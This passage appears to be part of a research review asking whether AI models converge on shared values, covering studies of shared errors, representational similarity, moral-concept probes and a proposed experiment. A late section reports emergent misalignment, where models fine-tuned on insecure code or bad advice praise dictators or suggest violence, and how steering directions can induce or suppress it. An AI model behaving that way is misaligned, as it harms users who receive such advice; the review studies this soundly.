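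Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They rescaled agreement much as Gröger and colleagues rescaled similarity, so that the level expected from accuracy alone counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. For example, two models that each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right would agree on about 65 per cent by chance, almost always because both were right. If they agree on 80 per cent, they score about 0.42, because they are that fraction of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

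When models agree on a wrong answer, it can't be because they both found the right one, but the error needn't have a common source either. The moon looks bigger near the horizon to almost everyone, and people don't learn this illusion from each other. Similarly, some questions have a tempting wrong option that misleads good reasoners. The official answer may also be wrong, in which case capable models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Shared "errors" would then rise with accuracy. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) therefore gives special weight to easy questions, where the same failure in several models is hard to explain by coincidence.

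Some evidence of shared error is weaker than it looks. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Each pair of models had errors that correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three models work like a single noisy oracle.

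However, subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts itself creates a correlation, because both errors are lower when an event happens and higher when it doesn't. If half the events happened and two forecasters picked probabilities completely at random, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. A better test would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

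*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) comes closer to measuring values, because its models had to judge how good something was. Sixteen models read transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and rated seven aspects of teaching and learning. Their ratings correlated more with each other than with trained experts' ratings. The web has almost no annotated transcripts of this kind, so the models probably weren't repeating ratings they had read. Hardy and Kim suspect that common pre-training gave the models a shared idea of good teaching.

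But the experts had watched the lessons on video, so some of the agreement among the models may come from having the same incomplete evidence. Hardy and Kim also report that the choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation in error when they compared ratings with how much the pupils learned. This figure has a similar weakness to Spiro's correlations. Every model's rating is compared with the same noisy measure of learning, so some of the error is shared however different the models are.

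### Agreement where many answers would do

Questions about values have no agreed correct answers, so researchers can't count shared mistakes in the same way. They can instead look at questions with many equally good answers. For example, if many models choose a river as a metaphor for time, the choice probably has a common source, since other metaphors would work just as well.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) examined when in training such habits appear. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from four models, at three stages of post-training. Each model's answers were already very similar to one another after the first stage, in which it learns from examples of instructions and responses. Later stages, which favour preferred or correct answers, made them only slightly more alike.

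The similarity might have come from the examples in that first stage. To test this, Fortier and colleagues trained a base model, one with no post-training, on about 1,000 examples. Thirty of these showed how to write a metaphor, but none used the five test topics. The model still favoured one image for most of the topics. Adding one example with that image raised its share to between 48 and 92 per cent of answers. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and neither did food images for the other topics.

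They also tested three base models without any further training. The prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's answer might. These were the most common images for each topic:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
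| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal or amplify habits from pre-training but doesn't introduce them. That seems too strong, because five to seven copies of the unusual example were enough to make the model use it. Commercial post-training is on a much larger scale, and Mazeika and colleagues changed a small model's preferences considerably with about 10,000 questions. The experiments are good evidence that many defaults come from pre-training, but they don't rule out that post-training can replace them.

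Pre-training text may contain chatbot answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest this is one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to settle on a favourite. A base model can therefore pick up the habits of other companies' assistants before its own developer does any post-training.

None of the five topics is a moral question, and most of the similarity the study measured is between answers from the same model. If values followed the same pattern, models would get similar preferences from pre-training, and developers with similar aims would strengthen those preferences. This would fit Mazeika and colleagues' hypothesis that training data drives utility convergence.

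### Varying the overlap on purpose

Researchers can test the effect of shared training directly by changing how much of their training two networks have in common. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image and language networks and varied the share of training examples that both networks in a pair saw, from none to all. Representational similarity, measured by CKA, generally rose with the overlap.

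They then varied the task while keeping the data the same. Every image had a shape, a digit and a colour. In one pair, the first network learned to name the shape and the second to name the digit. In other pairs the networks shared one label, and in the last pair both networks learned all three. The more labels two networks shared, the more similar their representations were.

This supports both the idea that shared data causes convergence and Huh and colleagues' idea that shared tasks do. But the design doesn't completely isolate the effect of shared tasks. The networks that learned all three labels had to sort images into 800 classes, compared with 8 or 10 for those that learned only one, so task difficulty could explain part of the rise. Even networks with no images in common were trained on images from the same collection, with the same kinds of object, so the study can't show how similar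 networks would be if their data came from very different sources.

Architecture may matter too, but the evidence depends on the measure. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, compared with 0.612 after training. This suggests that some of the similarity between trained models comes from their shared design. However, CKA can be high by chance in wide networks. *Displacement Geometry* used a measure based on the displacement from one item to another and found almost no similarity between untrained models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models with the same design resembled each other more than they resembled a model with a different design when measured by CKA, but not when measured by nearest-neighbour overlap.

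### Similar representations without shared text

Shared training text can't easily explain why language models resemble vision models that learned from images alone. Gröger and colleagues found that the two kinds of model still overlap in their nearest neighbours when the comparison is corrected for network size.

Text and images are still linked, because people decide what to write about and what to photograph. Both captions and photographs show many birthday cakes and few undersides of sofas. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that agreement across text, images and sound may reflect the human conditions under which the data is produced, rather than a deeper level of reality. Huh and colleagues themselves list the habits of AI researchers as a possible cause of convergence, since researchers often try to build systems that perform as humans do.

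Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, avoid human data by inventing languages. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. In each of four rounds, every symbol expands into two, producing 16 visible symbols at the end. Two languages share the rules for the early rounds but have different rules and symbols for the later ones, so a sentence and its translation have the same early rounds but look completely different.

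Doshi and colleagues trained a separate network on each language. The two networks still arranged translated sentences in similar ways in their middle layers, and the similarity was stronger when the languages shared more rounds. The researchers explain this by working out the best way to predict the next symbol, which is to infer the hidden symbols from the visible ones and then work back down. The middle layers hold the hidden symbols from the early rounds, which the two languages have in common.

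So networks can converge without sharing any text if their texts have the same hidden structure. In this experiment, the researchers built that structure into the texts. In human writing, some of it comes from the physical world, which all cultures share, and some may come from moral assumptions that only certain cultures hold. Networks trained on the writings of two cultures with different moral assumptions might form similar representations of dogs and rivers but not of who deserves punishment.

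### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out which cause matters most for values, researchers would have to vary capability, text and post-training separately. They could do it like this:

1. Assemble two large collections of text with no documents in common. Both should cover the same physical world, but their authors should disagree on many moral questions.
2. Train models of several sizes on each collection, using the same architecture.
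3. Post-train copies of every model in two ways, with different aims and without help from any existing model.
4. Measure what each model knows, how it represents the world and which outcomes it prefers, and correct the agreement in preferences for noise.

The explanations predict different trends in agreement on values as the models become more capable:

| Main cause of agreement | Different text, same post-training | Same text, different post-training |
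|---|---|---|
| Capability | Rises | Rises |
| Shared text | Stays flat or falls | Rises |
| Shared post-training | Rises | Stays flat or falls |

Some of the models needed to test this already exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists models trained only on historical text, with cut-off dates from 1875 to 1930 and between 340 million and 13 billion parameters. Different teams trained them on different sources, so the models differ in more than size.

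Models like these seem to absorb the attitudes of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained only on text written before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model continued with the hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. But the phrase was leading, and a larger model given a neutral opening from a news report wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, so they show that the models can express this prejudice but not how strongly it affects their preferences.

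The closest existing comparison of values is *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave twelve unfinished statements on contested moral topics to GPT-5.5 and to talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text published before 1931. One statement was about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve.

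This result is less decisive than it looks. Yakura and colleagues were studying how talking to a historical model changes people's views of the past, so they didn't need a neutral sample of moral questions, and four of the statements came from a list that ranked survey questions by how far public opinion had moved. GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side, so the researchers made it choose one. The models also differ enormously in size, capability and post-training, any of which could have contributed to the disagreement.

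Levine and colleagues, who built talkie, made a much better comparison possible by also training a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on text from the web. They provide it for controlled comparisons, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The twins perform similarly on basic language and number tasks. The modern twin scores higher on knowledge questions, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closes about half of that gap. For a programming test, Levine and colleagues trained matched pairs at several levels of computation, which is close to what the experiment needs. No published study seems to have fitted utilities to such pairs.

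Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to produce practice conversations with it, so researchers would have to use the base models or redo the post-training. Some later text also got into the historical training data, and talkie knows some details of the Second World War and its aftermath.

It would also be hard to find text that differs in values but not in beliefs. In Yakura and colleagues' study, talkie called spanking a child who misbehaves justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse". That reason is a claim about what spanking does, so better evidence could change talkie's verdict without changing its values. The experiment would therefore have to test whether the models still disagree when both accept the same facts.

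Even if agreement rose across both collections of text, the models would still share a source, because people wrote all of it. People in 1900 felt pain, loved their children and resented being cheated, as people do today. Values that reappear in models trained on text from either period could come from human nature, and a capable system that had never learned from humans might not share them.

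## Do different models represent good and bad in the same way?

Two models can give the same answers about values for quite different reasons, so the most direct test of the analogy is to compare their internal representations. If values converge as representations do, the vectors models use to distinguish good from bad should also become more alike. Researchers have found moral concepts inside many language models, but they have mostly studied one model at a time, and the results depend heavily on how they define a moral concept.

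### The hope that models will find human values by themselves

The main reason to expect different models to represent good and bad in the same way is the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposes that most of the high-level concepts people use reflect the structure of the world, so a wide range of learning systems will arrive at similar ones. A concept is natural in this sense if it summarises the information about something that is relevant far away from it. The position of each molecule in an oak makes no detectable difference to someone across the field, but knowing that it is an oak lets them expect shade and acorns. A network with limited capacity will do better if it stores the summary.

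Wentworth had already applied this idea to human values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He thinks of values as a property of humans, much as branching patterns are a property of trees. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain that person's values, but they would be hard to find, as trees would be in a molecular simulation of a forest. Neural networks, by contrast, often represent "tree" with a single neuron or direction in vector space. Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values.

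Training might then need only to point to that representation. Suppose developers reward a network for doing what people want, but their data is full of mistakes. The easiest way to score well may be to use the concept of human values that the network already has, and the network would then acquire a better goal than the data describes. Even in this hopeful case, Wentworth thought the network would likely learn the concept but put the chance of it then adopting the concept as its goal at 10 to 20 per cent. He put the chance of the whole path working in the short term at about 10 per cent.

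Wentworth's own main worry is that any data on what people want is only a proxy for it. Raters may reward an answer because it is true or because it sounds confident. A network that has learned a lot about people has also learned what impresses raters, and it could score better by aiming to impress them than by aiming to help. The data would have to be good enough to point the network towards human values but too poor to reveal how raters judge answers, and Wentworth admits that such data may not exist. A more capable network would presumably need less data to work out the raters' habits, so suitable data could be harder to find as networks improve.

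The hypothesis also covers far more than values. If "kindness" is a natural abstraction, then "cruelty", "flattery" and "paperclip" probably are too, and a capable network will have all four concepts. Having the concepts doesn't determine which of them, if any, becomes a goal. In the 2021 version, Wentworth describes the shared concepts as "inputs to human values", meaning the things people care about. For example, two voters can have the same concepts of liberty and safety but disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

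Critics question whether networks are finding concepts that exist independently of people, because people choose what to record and how. Cameras record the wavelengths human eyes can see, and microphones the pitches human ears can hear. Even scientific data comes from instruments that people built with their own theories in mind. Networks may therefore be converging on the human-scale world as people measure and describe it. This would make today's models more likely to know what people value, because their training data is full of human concerns. But a network that learned only from simulations of quantum mechanics might form concepts that people don't have.

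### How a probe finds a moral direction

To find a moral concept in a network, researchers usually collect two sets of sentences, run them through the network and compare the vectors from one layer. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and we want a direction for cruelty:

| Sentence | Vector |
|---|---|
| She kicked the dog | (6, 7) |
| He mocked the child | (8, 5) |
| She walked the dog | (3, 2) |
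| He dressed the child | (5, 2) |

The cruel sentences average (7, 6) and the neutral ones (4, 2). Subtracting the neutral average from the cruel one gives (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A sentence's score is the inner product of its vector with the direction. The cruel sentences score 9.2 and 8.8, and the neutral ones 3.4 and 4.6. A new sentence at (8, 6) would score 9.6, so we would guess that it describes something cruel.

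Researchers can also find a direction by training a linear probe. The probe starts with one weight for each neuron, and training adjusts the weights until the weighted sum separates the two sets of sentences as well as possible. The final weights, scaled to a length of 1, are the direction. Researchers can compare two directions in the same network by their cosine similarity, which is 0 if they are at right angles.

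A successful probe shows that the network's vectors contain the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding the direction the probe found to the network's vectors while it runs and checking whether its answers change. A direction that affects answers may still reflect only knowledge of what is good, which even a con artist can have.

### Moral concepts in base models

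In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral directions in seven base models from four families and in the post-trained version of each. They used moral foundations theory, which holds that human moral judgement draws on separate concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (roughly, purity). For each of these foundations, they computed a direction from about 200 short scenarios and tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

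The directions worked for all five foundations in all seven base models, although the threshold for success was low. A post about the foundation had to score higher than a comparison text more than 55 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Still, the result suggests that models acquire these distinctions in pre-training, where they learn from much of the same text, as the analogy would predict.

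Post-training then made care easier to distinguish in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity easier to distinguish in Mistral 7B, but it made all five foundations harder to distinguish in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B changed little. The analogy holds only if any convergence from pre-training survives post-training, and in these models different developers' methods had different effects on the same concepts.

Steering had similarly mixed results. Adding a direction shifted the answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in 68 of 70 cases, so the directions do affect what models say. But after post-training, the Qwen models responded only a quarter to half as strongly, while Llama 3.1 8B responded more than three times as strongly and Mistral 7B about 20 times as strongly. Some of those increases may only mean that base models are bad at answering questionnaires.

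Yu and colleagues show that each model can distinguish the foundations, but not that the models arrange them alike. One way to compare arrangements is to measure the angles between directions, which stay the same if the whole space is rotated. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures these angles in three base models, using the same five foundations plus liberty. The six directions were clearly distinct but pointed partly the same way. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

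The pattern was similar in all three models, but the same laboratory made them all, using the same method of splitting text into tokens and comparable training text. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that unrelated models would share the pattern. The directions may also be imprecise, because each probe for the smallest model had 2,049 parameters and was trained on only 64 sentences.

Moral psychologists would expect care, fairness and liberty to form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this grouping, but the test had almost no chance of finding any. These six moral foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which moral psychologists would put in different groups.

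The study also examined dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. The direction for a conflict between care and authority was partly a combination of the directions for care and for authority, but most of it was specific to the conflict. A model's representation of a dilemma can therefore capture what is at stake without showing which side the model would take.

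### Virtue and vice

Detecting that a text is about care is easier than separating care from harm. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, tested the harder distinction in 23 models with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters. They used a large collection of everyday actions that people had judged, and averaged each model's vectors for the most typical examples of each virtue and vice. Then they computed the cosine similarity between opposites:

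| Opposites | Average similarity | Models with a positive similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

A model may be able to distinguish care from harm even when its vectors for the two have a positive similarity. Comforting a crying child and mocking one both involve a crying child, so we would expect their vectors to have much in common, but a probe might still separate them. This fits Wu and Khosla's finding that the overall similarity between sentences depends much more on their topic than on who did what to whom.

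The models agree fairly well, since nearly all place authority close to subversion and all place sanctity far from degradation. This gives the analogy some support, but their shared arrangement differs from the one in human judgements. Some of the agreement may come from the test itself, because every model received the same actions. If the examples of sanctity and degradation happened to cover different topics, any competent model would separate them.

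The models also captured only part of how people grade actions. Most people would consider a killing a more typical case of harm than a slap, for example. Such ratings correlated with an action's closeness to its category's average vector at only 0.37 on average, and never above 0.55. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yu and colleagues' more positive result, because they tested whether models represent which concern a text raises, not how people would judge it.

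Models of different sizes had these weaknesses. Only gpt-oss-120b and a safety-focused version of it gave all five pairs a negative similarity, and most of the larger models did not. So the study gives little reason to think that models get closer to the human arrangement just by getting larger.

Li and colleagues also trained four models to give the same moral judgements as people. Accuracy soon rose to between 69 and 78 per cent, but the models' internal arrangement of the actions barely moved closer to the human one. A second method, which changed the arrangement directly, affected the judgements much less. Two models could therefore come to give the same moral answers without their representations of morality becoming more similar.

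### Does a probe work in a different model?

If two models represent ethics in the same way, a probe trained on one might also work on the other. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tried this with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model reasoned about moral scenarios in four steps, and a third model estimated how much each step drew on each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. The probes had to predict this mixture from the reasoning model's vectors. Lower numbers mean smaller errors:

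| Prediction method | Error for Llama | Error for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same model | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| The model's average mixture for that step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Probe trained on the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Equal shares for all five theories | 0.199 | 0.189 |

Moving a probe to the other model raised the error by 47.6 per cent for Llama and 32.5 per cent for Qwen. The transferred probes did worse than always guessing the model's average mixture. Huang and colleagues conclude that each model represents ethical reasoning mostly in its own way.

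But a probe can fail in this way even when two networks have exactly the same representation, as in the earlier example of two small networks whose vectors differ only by a quarter turn. In network A, "dog" is at (9, 2), "cat" at (8, 3) and "jellyfish" at (1, 7). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives 7, 5 and −6, so a positive score means "mammal". In network B, the same words are at (−2, 9), (−3, 8) and (−7, 1), and the same probe gives −11, −11 and −8. It classes all three as non-mammals, although the distances between the words are the same in both networks.

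Huang and colleagues don't describe any step that matches one model's coordinates to the other's, so their result can't show whether the models' representations really differ or are just rotated versions of each other. A fairer test would be to learn the rotation from sentences unrelated to ethics and then apply the probe. The probe also worked best at very different layers, the 63rd of 81 in Llama and the 17th in Qwen. This comparison doesn't depend on coordinates, but many other layers worked almost as well, so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

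The probes also predicted which theory a model was using, not whether it considered an action good or bad. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, came closer by training probes on moral verdicts. Their scenarios came from a benchmark with sections on duty, consequences, character, justice and common-sense morality. They trained probes on one section and tested them on another within the same model, which avoids the problem of comparing coordinates across models.

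In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on questions of duty worked fairly well on questions of character, but a probe trained on common-sense morality was close to chance on questions of justice. This is evidence against a single direction for good and bad. With such a direction, a probe trained on one section should work on all the others. The pattern varied between the six models in the study. In the Qwen models, for example, character was unusually separate from the other sections.

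However, Xu and colleagues later found that their probes relied partly on surface features of the benchmark's question templates. A probe that had learned the wording of one section would fail on another even if the model represented right and wrong the same way in both. Some of the differences between models may also come from how each model handles the templates.

### Morality or judgement in general?

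A direction that separates cruel sentences from neutral ones may be responding to anything bad, or to any sentence in which someone deserves criticism, rather than to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) introduces a test to distinguish these possibilities and applies it to 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

First, the researchers gave each model unfinished sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and found the ten attention heads that most affected its choice between words like "justified" and "wrong". Attention heads are the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words. To measure a head's effect, the researchers copied its output from one version of a sentence into a slightly different version and recorded how much the answer changed.

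Then they tested the same heads on 227 new pairs of phrases. In some pairs the phrases differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In others they differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of someone's evidence. A third group involved no judgement of anyone's conduct. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs.

The supposedly moral heads mattered just as much for the other kinds of judgement. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, was 1.00 when the sentence ended in "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. The heads also responded to phrases in which something good or bad simply happened to a person. So these models seem to use much the same heads to process a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut.

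Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are directions that a separate program learns so that it can describe a model's vectors as combinations of a few parts. The features that had seemed moral responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the sentence, and much less to what the sentence described.

The models could still identify which standard applied to a phrase. When asked what the phrase was "a matter of", they gave the same answer as the human judges 81 to 92 per cent of the time. Removing the direction that encoded the standard, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, had a small effect on moral verdicts. In seven of eight models, it reduced the preference for the morally better phrase by 2 to 11 per cent.

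These findings make the earlier ones harder to interpret, because a direction that separates moral from neutral text might represent judgement in general. Yu and colleagues partly guarded against this by comparing moral violations with breaches of convention. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared part of the six moral directions might reflect emotional charge.

The finding suggests that all 14 models have a general mechanism for judging things better or worse. It doesn't show that they judge the same things to be good, because a model that preferred mocking the child could use the same kind of mechanism to reach the opposite judgment.

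### Do models converge on beauty?

*Representing Beauty* (Rusnak, 2025) extends the Platonic Representation Hypothesis from what the world is like to a value, beauty. Rusnak took photographs that people had rated for beauty and measured how much each photograph's nearest neighbours overlapped between vision models. The overlap was greater for beautiful photographs than for unattractive or middling ones. This held even for VICReg, which learned from images alone.

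Rusnak checked two other explanations. The beautiful photographs might have been less varied, and overlap is higher in a collection with fewer subjects, so he kept only one image for each subject that an image classifier recognised. The models might also have learned a Western idea of beauty, so he added a collection of mainly Asian artworks rated by Chinese viewers, and included a model trained almost entirely on Chinese data. The difference persisted in both tests.

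From this, Rusnak argues that beauty has an objective basis in the physical world and attracts both human culture and machine perception. The experiment doesn't test either claim. Beautiful photographs may have clearer subjects, better light and simpler backgrounds, which would make them easier for any model to represent consistently. Rusnak himself points out that people also choose which images to take and share partly for their beauty.

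Even if he is right about beauty, the models agreed only about which beautiful images resemble each other. Two art dealers could sort a collection into the same groups and still want to buy different paintings. The experiment didn't test which images the models would judge beautiful or prefer, or whether agreement grows with capability.

### The missing comparison

To test the analogy directly, researchers would have to check whether models' representations of their own preferences become more alike as capability rises. Mazeika and colleagues came close when they used a probe to estimate fitted utilities, but they didn't compare the vectors behind those utilities across models. None of these studies of moral concepts compares internal utilities across models as capability rises.

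A good test would use models that differ in capability but have had the same post-training. Researchers would train a probe to predict one model's utilities, use value-neutral sentences to learn how that model's coordinates map onto a second model's, and then apply the probe to the second model. The most informative outcomes would be those that the two models rank differently. If the probe predicted the second model's own ranking, the models would have different preferences but represent them in the same way. If it predicted the first model's ranking instead, it would probably be detecting something that both models represent, such as how many people an outcome affects. For values to converge as the analogy requires, the probe would have to transfer better between more capable models, and those models' rankings would also have to become more similar.

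## Can models that share a representation act on it differently?

If a probe trained on one model's preferences worked in another model, the two models would represent the same information about outcomes. They could still use it differently, just as two referees can see the same foul and only one of them gives a penalty. Relevant evidence comes from comparisons of how models solve factual problems, and from experiments in which researchers train a model to behave badly and look at what changed inside it.

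### Similar processing, different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding*, by Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang, tested 16 language models from eight families on the same 800 problems, drawn equally from mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The main results are averages over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, which have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The other two models, with about 70 billion each, served as a check.

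Usama and Chang compared the models' vectors at the end of each problem, before the answer began. They split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would get the problem right. CKA between pairs of models averaged 0.875 in the layers before that point and 0.274 in the layers after it, with a large drop for almost every pair. Usama and Chang conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but produce answers in different ways.

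The later layers may differ simply because the models word their answers differently. These layers prepare the next word, so if one model is about to write "B" and another "The answer is B", their vectors could be quite different even if the models reasoned identically. The result also seems to depend on which layers count as late, because a separate comparison in the same paper gives deep layers an average CKA of 0.917, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

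Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more alike on problems that few of them solved than on problems that most of them solved. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models become alike because they represent reality well. One possible reason is that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they can't solve, which reduces the differences in how they process it. In six models, attention was more spread out on harder problems, but this is only a correlation.

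Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so the models that succeed have to work in similar ways. The study didn't include moral dilemmas, but they may be more like the science problems because they usually allow several lines of reasoning.

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe to predict whether one model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9 per cent it would have scored by always predicting the more common result. Like the transferred ethics probes, this one may have done badly partly because the models' coordinates differ.

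Next they removed the information from each model. To remove a direction, researchers subtract the part of each vector that lies along it. With the cruelty direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, "She kicked the dog" moves from (6, 7) to (0.48, −0.36), and "She walked the dog" moves from (3, 2) to (0.96, −0.72). Both sentences now score 0 for cruelty, so that direction no longer separates them.

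Removing the information about correctness changed 1.5 per cent of answers in a test that used the five problems all 14 models had solved, and 5.5 per cent in a test on a larger set. The models therefore shared information that had little effect on their answers. But this information might not matter much to any model, since a model may not need to estimate whether it will be right in order to work out an answer.

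The study's results warrant caution because its models are small by current standards, its CKA scores are not corrected for chance, and untrained networks also scored high. Experiments in which researchers deliberately change a model's behavior are easier to interpret, because researchers can compare the same network before and after the change.

### How one bad habit spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of computer code with security holes. When they asked it about unrelated subjects, it sometimes praised dictators or suggested violence as a way to make quick money. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful examples leads to broad bad behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a broader set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment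 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The model apparently generalised from what the code implied about whoever was writing it, rather than from the code itself.

Other researchers got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They also found that fine-tuning one base model separately on different subjects moved its vectors in nearly the same direction. In another study that Nadaf cites, Casademunt and colleagues looked for directions linked to misalignment by comparing a model before and after harmful training. When they repeated the training with these directions removed, misalignment fell to about a tenth of its earlier level.

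This convergence is limited. Copies of one base model start with the same coordinates and concepts, so it is less surprising that they move the same way than it would be for networks with nothing in common.

Nadaf tested whether the shared directions exist before any harmful training. He had an ordinary chat model with 14 billion parameters read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Any difference in the vectors therefore had to come from the description of the speaker. He did this for code, medicine, finance and sports, and for each subject kept the four directions that captured most of the difference. The sets from different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

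He then removed the shared directions from the model's vectors, or added them, at different times:

| Intervention | Effect on misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove throughout harmful training | From 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove after training, as the model answers | About a third fewer | No reduction |
| Add to the original model | From 0.0% to as much as 45.4% | No misalignment |

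The directions can produce the behaviour. Removing them during training stopped the model from acquiring it, and also from learning the narrow habit of giving bad advice. Removing them after the model had acquired the behaviour left about two thirds of it in place. Nadaf can't tell whether removing them during training prevents misalignment in particular or prevents the model from playing any bad character.

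All these results come from one model. Nadaf also trained it on Betley and colleagues' code, but its answers didn't show the original contrast between the insecure and educational versions. Misaligned answers made up 1.8 to 5.2 per cent after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether separate fine-tunes also use the same parts of the network. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's vectors towards misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

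They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Harmful training | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to the bad behaviour but don't account for all of it, especially in the medical copy. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another and measured how far this restored the recipient's preference for a fixed set of misaligned answers. On average, the transplants restored between 59 and 119 per cent of what the recipient's own heads had contributed, so the heads seem to function similarly but not identically across copies. These tests used only nine prompts,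 and all the fixed answers came from the medical copy.

### One distinction, opposite conduct

Nadaf found the shared directions in a model that was still well behaved. Both that model and the reckless one it became could distinguish careful speakers from reckless ones. Suppose both versions rate financial tips for recklessness, giving 2 to paying off a debt and 9 to borrowing money for lottery tickets. One version recommends the tip with the lowest rating and the other the tip with the highest. A probe would find the same ratings in both, much as the two agents in the earlier example held the same beliefs but wanted opposite outcomes. So even a successful moral probe doesn't show how a model will act.

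Even a developer who knows the direction can get an unwelcome result by steering with it. Nadaf describes an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misaligned direction during harmful training. Misaligned answers rose from 24 to 51 per cent. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the steering. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

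### Do values come in bundles?

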